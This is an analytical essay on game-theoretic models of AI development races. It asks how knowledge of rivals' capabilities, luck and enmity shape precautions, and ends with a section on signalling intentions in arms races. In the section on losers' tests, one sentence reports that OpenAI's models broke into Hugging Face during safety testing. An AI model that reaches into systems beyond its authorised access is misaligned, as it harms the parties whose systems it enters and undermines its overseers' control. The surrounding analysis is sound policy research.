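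The cliff also does less damage if teams can't make tiny cuts to safety. According to the post, a company probably couldn't move a minute fraction of one researcher's effort from safety to speed. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give states only two choices, to pause with complete safety or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal. But if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, a mutual pause becomes stable, provided that each side trusts the other to keep it.

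Applying those two choices to Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs shows why. Suppose two teams know they are exactly equal. If both pause, each wins half the time and has an average payoff of 1 − *e*/2. A team that races against a pausing rival is sure to win but gets only 0.85, so neither gains by breaking the pause if enmity (*e*) is 0.3 or less. The mutual pause is still fragile, because racing remains the best response to a rival that races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, as in a stag hunt. In the original model, where teams can make cuts of any size, two equal teams take no precautions unless enmity is zero.

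*Safety Not Guaranteed* makes a similar argument about gaps, with a model of states that may use a new technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Races with more than one move

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its level of safety once and never sees the other's choice. Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a model with one move leaves out any benefit of being able to observe and respond.

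In one model, two firms keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each advance by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, a firm would stop if its rival did too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

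But faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

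*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models a race in which firms can pause and restart. When the risk of disaster is low, no agreement to go slowly can last, no matter how soon rivals see each other's progress. When the risk is high, such an agreement can last with any fixed delay in seeing that progress. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the delay is short enough for the threat of a renewed race to deter cheating. In all three cases, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium.

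These models mostly concern knowledge of what a rival is doing, while Armstrong and colleagues study knowledge of what it can do. A single report from inside a company could reveal both. It might show a competitor that the company has kept its promise to slow down and that it is only slightly ahead.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier moves, and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. This suggests that a model in which competitors choose only once, at the same time, misses part of how people race. But a laboratory game cannot show how large these effects would be in a company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation to lose.

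### What secrecy would cost

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is high. But they add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and so to reach an agreement if they need one.

Under the paper's formula, both teams could gain from an agreement to take complete precautions. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and one team is publicly ahead by 0.1. Without an agreement, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. The leader's average payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. With the agreement, the leader would still win, but its payoff would rise to 1 and the laggard's to 0.5.

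The laggard would have good reason to sign the agreement and then break it. It could win, and raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9, by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9. The leader would therefore want to check the laggard's precautions, and a policy of secrecy would make that harder.

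## How luck in innovation changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues added to the model in a paper published online in 2023 and in print in 2024. Their players are states racing for a dangerous military technology, though an earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explicitly about AI.

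### Decisiveness

A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as before. If its performance is ahead of its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is *decisiveness*, or how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. Suppose a state is ahead by 0.2. If *m* is 2, it wins 60 per cent of the time, and if *m* is 20, it wins 98 per cent of the time. When *m* is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

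The rest of the model is the same, with *µ* for the highest possible capability and *e* for enmity.

Luck matters most to rivals who know that they are equal. Suppose both choose safety *s*, and one then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, which is worth *mεes*/4 to it, and the added risk of disaster costs it *ε*/2, as before. The two balance when

*s* = 2/(*em*)

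With enmity at 0.9, equal rivals take complete precautions if *m* is 2.2 or less. Their safety is 0.56 when *m* is 4 and 0.11 when *m* is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, their safety would be zero.

### Close rivals and distant ones

When capabilities are public, what the states learn can make them more or less careful. Each has a strong reason to skimp on safety if they find that they are close, but if they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead. The table shows the risk of disaster for three gaps in capability, with enmity at 0.9.

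| Gap in capability | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Luck greatly reduces the danger when competitors are evenly matched, but increases it when the gap is wide, because a reckless laggard sometimes wins. In the middle row, the race is more dangerous with a little luck than with none.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states compete less when they discover a wide gap, but in this example only the leader does. When *m* is 4, a state's safety falls from 0.56 if it is level with its rival to 0.46 if it is 0.5 behind and 0.40 if it is 1 behind. The state that is 1 behind does little damage only because it wins just 17 per cent of the time. Similarly, participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

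### What the propositions establish

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the earlier model: states know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. They report that in the first two conditions, risk always rises with *m* unless risk is zero. When capabilities are public knowledge, they claim only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one that is almost pure luck.

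They also find that knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing one's own capability. A state that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, but without that information it must assume it already has an even chance of winning.

When *m* is no more than 1/*e*, information makes no difference. In all three conditions, it is an equilibrium for both states to take complete precautions, because cutting safety never raises a state's chance of winning enough to justify the risk.

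Emery-Xu and colleagues' most important claim is that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless *m* is high. The argument depends on how quickly luck weakens the temptation to cut corners. For states that know they are equal, halving *m* from 20 to 10 halves the benefit of a small cut in precautions. A state that doesn't know the gap must average over all possible gaps, and most of them are too wide for a small cut to matter at either value of *m*. If *µ* is 1.44 and both states take the same precautions, halving *m* from 20 to 10 reduces this average benefit by only 5 per cent. They therefore expect safety to improve faster under public knowledge as *m* falls.

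### The plotted example

They illustrate the claim with a graph for *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge becomes the riskiest condition once *m* passes about 6. Their formulas give approximately these risks of disaster:

| *m* | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
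| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

In these rows, the results for private and public knowledge differ by at most about 6 percentage points, and both are roughly 30 points or more above the result for no knowledge. Even on the paper's own figures, whether states know their own strength matters much more than the choice between openness and secrecy.

The formula behind the column for private knowledge also has a problem. It treats luck as an addition to a rival's capability, but in the game luck acts on performance. Stronger states take more precautions, so states differ less in performance than in capability, and the same amount of luck changes the outcome more often. States therefore gain less from cutting corners than the formula implies.

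If luck acts on performance, solving the game numerically gives a risk of about 24 per cent under private knowledge when *m* is 4, instead of 36 per cent. Public knowledge is then riskier, at 31 per cent. It is still riskier when *m* is 3, at about 18 per cent compared with 14 per cent under private knowledge. In this example, a little luck makes public knowledge riskier than it is with no luck. A lot of luck makes both conditions safer, but it does not appear to make public knowledge the safer of the two.

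Without luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas settle the comparison exactly. If *µ* is at least 1 + *e*, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge whenever

*µ* > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*)

When enmity is 0.5, this means any *µ* above about 1.67. When enmity is 0.9, the right side is 1.64, which is below 1 + *e* = 1.9, so public knowledge is riskier for every *µ* from 1.9 upwards. The paper prints a stricter condition, which doesn't agree with these formulas. In the plotted example, the two risks are almost exactly equal without luck, which explains the tie in the last row.

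So openness can still be safer when enmity is low, as in the original model. The case that luck alone makes it safer is weaker than the paper suggests.

### When the loser's tests are dangerous too

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a state that loses the race may have run dangerous tests along the way. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, and that incident did not depend on OpenAI winning a race.

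In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average of both states' precautions, with a weight of *γ* on the winner's and 1 − *γ* on the loser's. If states know nothing about capabilities, each one's safety is multiplied by

1 − *e*(1 − *γ*)

unless the original formula gave more than complete safety, in which case there is some slack before precautions fall.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, so *γ* is 0.5. The multiplier is then 0.55. In the plotted example with *m* = 10, the risk of disaster rises from 11 to 51 per cent. With *m* = 4, it rises from 0 to 42 per cent.

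The increase occurs because a state's precautions reduce its own chance of winning, while part of what they protect is now the rival's victory, which is worth only 0.1 to it. Factories that share a river have a similar reason to pollute it, since each would share the benefits of its own restraint with the others.

But a weak state that expects to lose now also has some reason to be careful, because its own tests could cause a disaster that hurts it too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the incentive to shirk is stronger, and in their simulations, risk rises under public knowledge as well. Under private knowledge, fairly strong states can become the most reckless. The researchers suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay less attention to weak competitors and more to strong ones, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

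The model also allows states to differ in how much they fear a disaster. A cautious state takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing a cautious one, because losing to a careless rival is more likely to end in disaster. The model assumes that democracies are more cautious.

### Judging decisiveness in practice

Nobody can observe *m* directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is a version of an existing one. *m* can also rise during a race. For example, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but the range was far narrower by 1942.

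Rivals act on what they believe about *m*, even when they are wrong. A government that wrongly thinks a little more speed will surely win the race will cut corners for an advantage that doesn't exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk in this way. They add that a state that thinks the race is mostly luck might still cut safety if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. Accurate information about how uncertain the research is could therefore calm a race, whatever the rivals know about each other's strength.

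In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the behaviour of AI companies as a reason to doubt the original model. They write that leading laboratories regularly published results on capabilities yet continued to invest significantly in safety. They argue that developers who know they are close still won't take large risks if the path to success is even moderately uncertain.

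That is possible, but low enmity would produce the same behaviour. In the formula for equal rivals, safety depends only on the product of *e* and *m*. Two companies with an enmity of 0.2 in a very decisive race (*m* = 20) would choose a safety of 0.5, and so would two bitter rivals with an enmity of 0.8 in a race with much more luck (*m* = 5). An outsider who saw only their precautions could not tell the two cases apart. Companies may also invest in safety because of regulators or customers, whom the model leaves out.

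A better test would compare developers' resources with their results. *m* is probably high if the developer with the most computing power and the best researchers nearly always makes the next breakthrough, and probably low if breakthroughs often come from developers with fewer resources. Even this would be a rough guide. A developer can make a breakthrough without winning the race, and the lead could also change hands often because the leading developers have nearly equal resources.

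Emery-Xu and colleagues end their post by warning readers not to rely heavily on any one model, including their own, and urging them to check its assumptions against real races.

### What later models add

The 2026 formal models most directly relevant to information between AI developers concern how soon each developer learns what the other has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can agree to advance no faster than safety research does, and its formulas give the longest such delay that the agreement can survive at intermediate levels of risk.

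Suppose a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year when it races, and a racing rival lowers them at 10 per cent a year. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. If going beyond the safe level brings a 6 per cent annual risk of disaster, the agreement can survive a delay of up to about 10 months in the firms' news about each other. If the annual risk is 9 per cent, it can survive a delay of about six years. The more dangerous the technology, the less the firms need timely news, because cheating is less attractive.

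The paper suggests that placing outside evaluators in the companies, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could shorten the delay. These evaluators would reveal a rival's capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that disclosure can make a close race more reckless, but in this paper it helps because firms can respond to it.

Fudenberg and Koh also put numbers on their finding that faster detection can destroy cooperation before restoring it. Two firms can stop for good, but each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is a rational firm that would ever stop. What they can achieve depends on how long, on average, a firm takes to learn that its rival has stopped:

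- If it takes 2.5 periods, two rational firms can both stop at once, because waiting for proof would mean too long a spell of dangerous racing.
- If it takes 1 period, waiting for proof is cheap enough to be tempting, but stopping first is still too risky. Every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes better than racing forever, since a rational rival would soon see it and follow.

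The very low level of trust makes this an extreme case.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, from the danger each laboratory imposes on the others, and from the contest between them. If most of it comes from impatience, even perfect information about rivals would do little to slow the race.

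## How leaders and laggards change their effort when they see the score

A research race can last for years, and rivals learn along the way who has made progress. In the 1980s economists studied how such news changes effort, usually in companies racing for a patent. Their models leave out safety, so effort means spending on research. The best-known result, from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), is that the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

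### A race with two breakthroughs

In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) reach a similar result with a race simple enough to work through by hand. Two firms each need two breakthroughs, one in research and one in development, and the first to make both wins a prize. Each firm can always see the other's progress. More spending brings a breakthrough sooner, but with diminishing returns.

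Suppose the prize is worth 90, and a firm that wants a chance *p* of a breakthrough each month has to spend 300*p*² a month. A 5 per cent chance then costs 0.75 a month, and a 10 per cent chance costs 3. A firm should increase *p* until the cost of a little more speed equals what a breakthrough would gain it:

600*p* = (value of its position after a breakthrough) − (value of its position now)

The calculation starts at the end of the race, when both firms have made one breakthrough. If each works at 10 per cent a month, one of them will win after five months on average, and each will have spent an average of 15. Each has an even chance of the prize, so its position is worth 45 − 15, or 30. Winning would raise that to 90, a gain of 60. This equals the marginal cost of effort at that speed, 600 × 0.1, so neither firm would do better at another speed.

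The same equation gives the earlier positions, if we ignore the cost of waiting.

| Firm's position | Value of position | Gain from a breakthrough | Chance per month | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no breakthroughs yet | 23.6 | 32.3 | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| One ahead | 55.9 | 34.1 | 5.7% | 0.97 |
| One behind | 7.4 | 22.6 | 3.8% | 0.42 |
| Level, one breakthrough each | 30.0 | 60.0 | 10.0% | 3.00 |

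The follower slows down because its next breakthrough would only get it into an expensive contest between equals. The leader has less reason to hurry than a firm in a tied race, because it already holds a position worth 55.9. If the follower catches up, the leader loses much of that value and the follower has a real chance of winning, so their combined spending jumps from 1.4 to 6 a month. Their efforts are also strategic complements, because a faster rival makes a firm's present position worth less and so gives the firm more reason to escape it.

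Grossman and Shapiro prove that the leader always outspends the follower, and that both speed up when the follower catches up. They can't prove what happens just after one firm takes the lead, but in their simulations a follower that stayed in the race always slowed down, and the leader usually sped up.

Sometimes the follower gives up. If each firm in the example also had to pay 1 a month to keep its project open, the follower would quit as soon as it learned it was behind, and the leader would slow from 7.6 to 5.8 per cent a month. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out, depending on whether the rival can leapfrog the leader.

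A follower slows down if it only hears that its rival has made a breakthrough, but if it obtains the result, through a licence or by theft, the firms are level again. In the example without fixed costs, drawing level cuts the average time to the finish from 12.6 months to 5 and raises the firms' remaining spending from 26.7 to 30.

### News that the goal can be reached

In these models everyone knows that the goal is achievable. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) considers firms that don't know how hard the research is. A rival's success still puts a firm further behind, but it can also encourage it ("If you can do that, why not me?" in Choi's words) by suggesting that the project is easier than the firm feared.

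The example shows how this can reverse the follower's response. Suppose the firms see a 30 per cent chance that the research breakthrough is possible. The breakthrough would raise a firm to a position worth 55.9, but given the doubt, the firm acts as if the gain were at most 16.8, which justifies a speed of no more than 2.8 per cent a month. When its rival succeeds, the firm learns that the breakthrough is possible. Achieving it is now worth 22.6 to the firm, which speeds up to 3.8 per cent a month. By the same arithmetic, any firm that had put the chance below about 40 per cent would work harder after falling behind.

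Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that as time passes without success, firms grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. Suppose two firms each think there is a 50 per cent chance that a breakthrough is possible, and that if it is, each has a 5 per cent chance of making it in any month. After a year of its own failures, a firm should lower its estimate to 35 per cent, or to 23 per cent if it knows that its rival has also failed for a year. An accurate report that a competitor is stuck can therefore slow both firms, whereas a false rumour of success could keep them racing for a breakthrough that is impossible.

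Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) study when the organiser of a research contest should reveal such progress. An organiser that wants a quick result has good reason to announce a breakthrough if the other contestants doubt that the goal is possible. If they already believe it is, they mainly learn from the announcement that they are losing. In the worked example, it would cut a confident follower's speed from 5.4 to 3.8 per cent a month. A government that wanted to slow a race would prefer the opposite policy, and would try hardest to keep the first proof that the goal is possible secret.

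Firms may also choose what their rivals learn. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that firms conceal their breakthroughs when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects those who were already using a technology in secret. Public information about who is ahead may therefore be least complete in the most important races.

### Races in the laboratory

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested some of these predictions on 94 people, who raced in anonymous pairs to collect 16 points and win a prize of 20. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy 1 point for 0.2, or buy 2 points for 0.8. If both players invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. Players could see each other's scores and past choices.

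In theory, two players who are level should both invest 2 points every round. If they start from zero, this leaves them with 10.4 between them, when they could have earned 16.8. A player who is at least 2 points behind should give up, and the leader should then coast at 1 point a round. The actual averages were:

| | Behind | Ahead | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long races | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.65 |
| Short races | 0.96 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

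The order matches the theory's prediction, but followers were much less discouraged than predicted. Players who began a race behind were 2 or 4 points down, and in theory they should have invested nothing. Most of what followers spent was probably wasted, since players who began ahead won about 95 per cent of the time. Followers invested less in the second half of each session. In the sessions that began with short races, their average investment fell from 0.97 to 0.59, so some of them may have needed experience to realise they had little chance of winning.

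Other experiments gave more mixed results. Kassab and Xie report that Zizzo (2002), who tested Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stiffer product-market competition raised investment by firms that were level and lowered it for laggards. The evidence therefore supports intense effort between equals better than any exact rule about how leaders and followers differ. None of these results shows that publishing the score increases total effort, because testing that would require comparing these races with ones in which players could not see the score.

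### Laggards that gamble

A laggard that learns it is behind can cut its effort, or it can abandon a slow, promising method for a worse one that it can use immediately.

Kim and Poggi model a race in which two firms choose between building a product with an old technology and researching a faster one. Suppose building with the old technology takes 24 months on average, while discovering the new one takes 12 months on average and cuts the building time to 6. Both firms should start with research, because research and building together take 18 months on average. If one firm then sees that the other has discovered the new technology, it has a 17 per cent chance of winning if it continues its research and a 20 per cent chance if it builds with the old technology, so it switches. When discoveries are private, neither firm can react to the other's discovery, and each keeps researching or, after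 a while, moves part of its resources to the old technology.

The old technology in that model is slow but harmless, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the option a laggard can use immediately may cause a disaster for both sides. Two states gain knowledge of a new technology at random, through three levels, and each always knows the other's level. In every period, a state can wait or try to use the technology. Trying a version at the limit of its knowledge is riskier than trying a simpler one it understands well. A state that reaches the top level can win safely.

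Two states that are level at the middle stage can afford some caution. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning safely. It pays one of them to try the simpler version only if

*et* > 2*δ*

where *e* is enmity, *t* is the chance that an attempt ends the race one way or the other, and *δ* is the chance that it causes a disaster. If *t* is 0.14 and *δ* is 0.01, both wait as long as enmity is no more than about 0.14.

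A state one level behind faces much worse odds. With the settings from one of the paper's illustrations, its attempt ends the race just as often, but causes a disaster 11 per cent of the time and wins only 3 per cent of the time. If the leader is already trying to use the technology, the laggard will almost certainly lose by waiting. Compared with losing, a disaster is worse by 1 − *e* and a victory is better by *e*, so the gamble makes sense when 3*e* is greater than 11(1 − *e*), or when enmity is above about 0.79.

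The table below shows the risks of disaster from solving the whole game with these numbers and a 1 per cent chance per period that each state moves up a level. Where more than one equilibrium exists, the table uses the safest.

| Enmity | States level | One state behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 41% |

At moderate enmity, a gap between leader and laggard is safer than a tie, if sometimes only slightly, because the laggard waits. Between bitter rivals, a gap is six times as dangerous as a tie. The laggard can cause a disaster that harms the leader, however careful the leader is. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which rivals who know they are far apart are safe because a sufficiently large lead allows the winner to take complete precautions, however bitter the rivalry.

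The disagreement comes from two assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues let only the winner cause a disaster, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a laggard's failed attempt can cause one too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also assumes that when the laggard gets to make an attempt, its chance of success does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. The paper calls its assumptions about how races end "crucial" and expects quite different behaviour in races where a laggard gives up once the gap is wide enough. It also fixes the speed of research, so its laggards cannot respond to bad news by spending less, whereas Grossman and Shapiro's do.

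Even in the model, a laggard is dangerous only if it can field something that might win, however bitter the rivalry. The same gap in knowledge could therefore carry very different risks, depending on two things that a report of the gap alone would leave out: how well an inferior version of the technology works and how much the laggard minds losing.

News about safety can backfire in a similar way. In another example from the paper, with enmity at 0.3 and one state behind, both states use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither uses the technology while one is behind, and if they draw level they use only a safer version. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes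 wait to share safety results until the results reduce the danger substantially. It also warns that if rivals can no longer keep secrets, laggards that were too weak to be a threat may learn enough to start taking risks with the technology.

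## Why capabilities are easier to measure than intentions

News about a rival's intentions can affect a race differently from news about its capabilities, and governments mostly learn about capabilities. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said that from the mid-1960s until the Soviet collapse, American intelligence knew roughly how many combat aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had and where it kept them, but was much less sure why the Soviets wanted so many. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who quotes Tenet in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), also cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal on why armed forces are hard to hide. They live in identifiable garrisons, must exercise from time to time, and are usually too numerous to disguise.

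Forces also take time to build, so a government that misses a new tank factory this year may notice the tanks next year. And it can check one method against another. If satellites, informants and published budgets would each miss a secret armoured division half the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Outsiders can establish how many ships are in a harbour, though governments still miscount, sometimes badly, and software leaves fewer traces than a shipyard.

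### Why intentions leave so little to measure

An intention may exist only in the minds of a few people. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato points out that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them and can lie if anyone asks.

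States also have reasons to fake their intentions. An aggressor may act peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may act aggressive to deter attackers. What states say can still be informative. Trager argues that because a threat can damage a whole relationship, a state that makes one shows some resolve. But a promise of peace usually carries no such risk.

A state may not have a single intention to discover. In 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff thought the timing of any German attack on Britain depended partly on the balance between Nazi moderates and extremists. A new leader can also change a state's aims much faster than anyone can change its army. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan under Leonid Brezhnev in 1979 and announced its withdrawal under Mikhail Gorbachev in 1988, when the American defence establishment still thought Soviet military power was growing.

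Even full access to a state's records may not settle what it intended. Rosato notes that scholars who have archives and hindsight still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination in Europe.

### Can a government ever know enough?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, concludes that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, so great powers will keep competing. He doubts, for example, that a shared ideology lets states trust one another, because he counts Germany as liberal, along with four of the powers it fought in the First World War. In his policy brief, he predicts that the United States and China will compete intensely if China's rise continues.

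John Mearsheimer bases his theory of world politics on uncertainty about intentions. His fellow theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that states would compete for security simply because they want to survive and have no government above them. In *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer argues that these conditions lead to competition only if states can also never be certain of one another's intentions.

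Certainty is almost surely impossible, but a state may not need it. In the original worked example, an ordinary country could hold back if it thought the chance of facing an armed rival was below 20 per cent. Evidence that lowered its estimate from 25 to 15 per cent would make restraint possible, although the country would still be far from certain. Slenzok makes a related criticism in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, arguing that the assumption of uncertainty is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one interprets it.

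Rosato's argument about future intentions is stronger, and it resembles Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors. More evidence about today's leaders does little to show what a rival will want after a new technology emerges or the balance of power shifts.

### A signal that an aggressor would not send

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2015). The most precise case for optimism is Kydd's reassurance game, which relies on *costly signals*, actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by copying (*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, 2000).

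Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give the game payoffs that make it easy to see when such a signal works. In the second of its two rounds, they are:

| | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It arms and its rival doesn't | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It shows restraint and its rival arms | −1 | −1 |

Both types suffer equally if a rival exploits them, but only the hostile type would rather exploit a restrained rival than show restraint too. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *α*, which measures the stakes of that round.

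Suppose *α* is 1 and each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is peaceful. Both expect peaceful states to show restraint in the first round and hostile states to arm, and each will trust only a rival that showed restraint.

A peaceful state that shows restraint has a one-in-three chance of earning 2 in both rounds. Otherwise it meets a hostile rival, loses 1 in the first round and arms in the second. Its average payoff is 4/3 − 2/3, or 0.67. If it armed at once, it would average 0.33.

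A hostile state could pretend to be peaceful and then arm in the second round. Against a peaceful rival it would gain 1 in the first round and 2 in the second, but against a hostile one it would lose 1, for an average of 0.33. It averages more, 0.67, by arming at once. Each type therefore does what the other side expects, and restraint in the first round proves that a state is peaceful.

The table shows what happens at other stakes.

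| *α* | Peaceful, restraint | Peaceful, arms | Hostile, restraint | Hostile, arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When *α* is 0.3, restraint is so cheap that a hostile state would copy it in order to take advantage of its rival later. When *α* is 3, a peaceful state won't risk it. If *t* is the chance that a rival is peaceful, and is below one half, the signal separates the two types when

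2*t* < *α* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

In this example, *α* has to lie between 0.67 and 2. Kydd correctly emphasises that some suitable range exists however little the states trust each other, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. If *t* is 0.1, *α* has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and a government that slightly misjudged its rival's suspicion, or the value of what it was giving up, would send a signal that was too minor to be convincing or too dangerous.

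Weapons that serve both attack and defence make the choice harder. Suppose a state can show restraint only by giving up tanks that it also needs to defend itself, so that it loses 2*α* instead of *α* if its rival arms. When *α* is 1, restraint is worth 0 on average to a peaceful state, so it arms. A smaller step, with *α* between 0.4 and 0.67, would still work. Buying supposedly defensive weapons has the opposite problem, because an aggressor may be happy to buy them too. Air defences, for example, can protect an advancing army as well as a city.

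Rosato thinks this problem prevents such signals from working. He notes that governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Great powers also need a mixture of weapons for their several missions. He finds that they have rarely made meaningful cuts, since such cuts can leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd predicts, pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round if the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. Fewer than 60 per cent of the friendly signals came from peaceful players at the lowest stakes, compared with almost 85 per cent at the highest.

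But the players cooperated far less than the theory predicts. When there was a one-in-three chance that a partner was peaceful, pairs of peaceful players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players had been told the exact odds and payoffs, which nobody can tell a government.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

In *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev (1988) promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people in two years without asking for anything in return. He would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units. He chose these units in an attempt to make defence easier to tell from attack, because an army needs to cross rivers under fire mainly if it plans to advance. In the text printed by the Los Angeles Times (1988), he said the remaining forces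 would become "clearly defensive".

The cuts were large, covering about 10 per cent of Soviet troops, 18 per cent of tanks and 27 per cent of artillery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*. But a British minister who welcomed the cuts estimated that the Warsaw Pact would still lead NATO in tanks and artillery by about 2.5 to 1, down from about 3 to 1 (Hansard, 1988). In terms of Kydd's game, a sceptic could argue that the cuts did not reliably signal peaceful intentions, since an aggressor might also accept a slightly smaller advantage if NATO relaxed in return.

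The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked whether the Soviets would destroy the 5,000 tanks they withdrew from Eastern Europe, store them or station them further back. Tanks that could return would be a much weaker signal. The Soviet general staff addressed part of this doubt later that month by inviting foreign observers and journalists to watch the withdrawals, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

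President Reagan needed little persuading by then. In May he had said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Yarhi-Milo attributes Reagan's change of mind partly to earlier Soviet steps that involved sacrifice, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and partly to his private meetings with Gorbachev. People who were still suspicious are therefore a better test of the troop cuts' effect.

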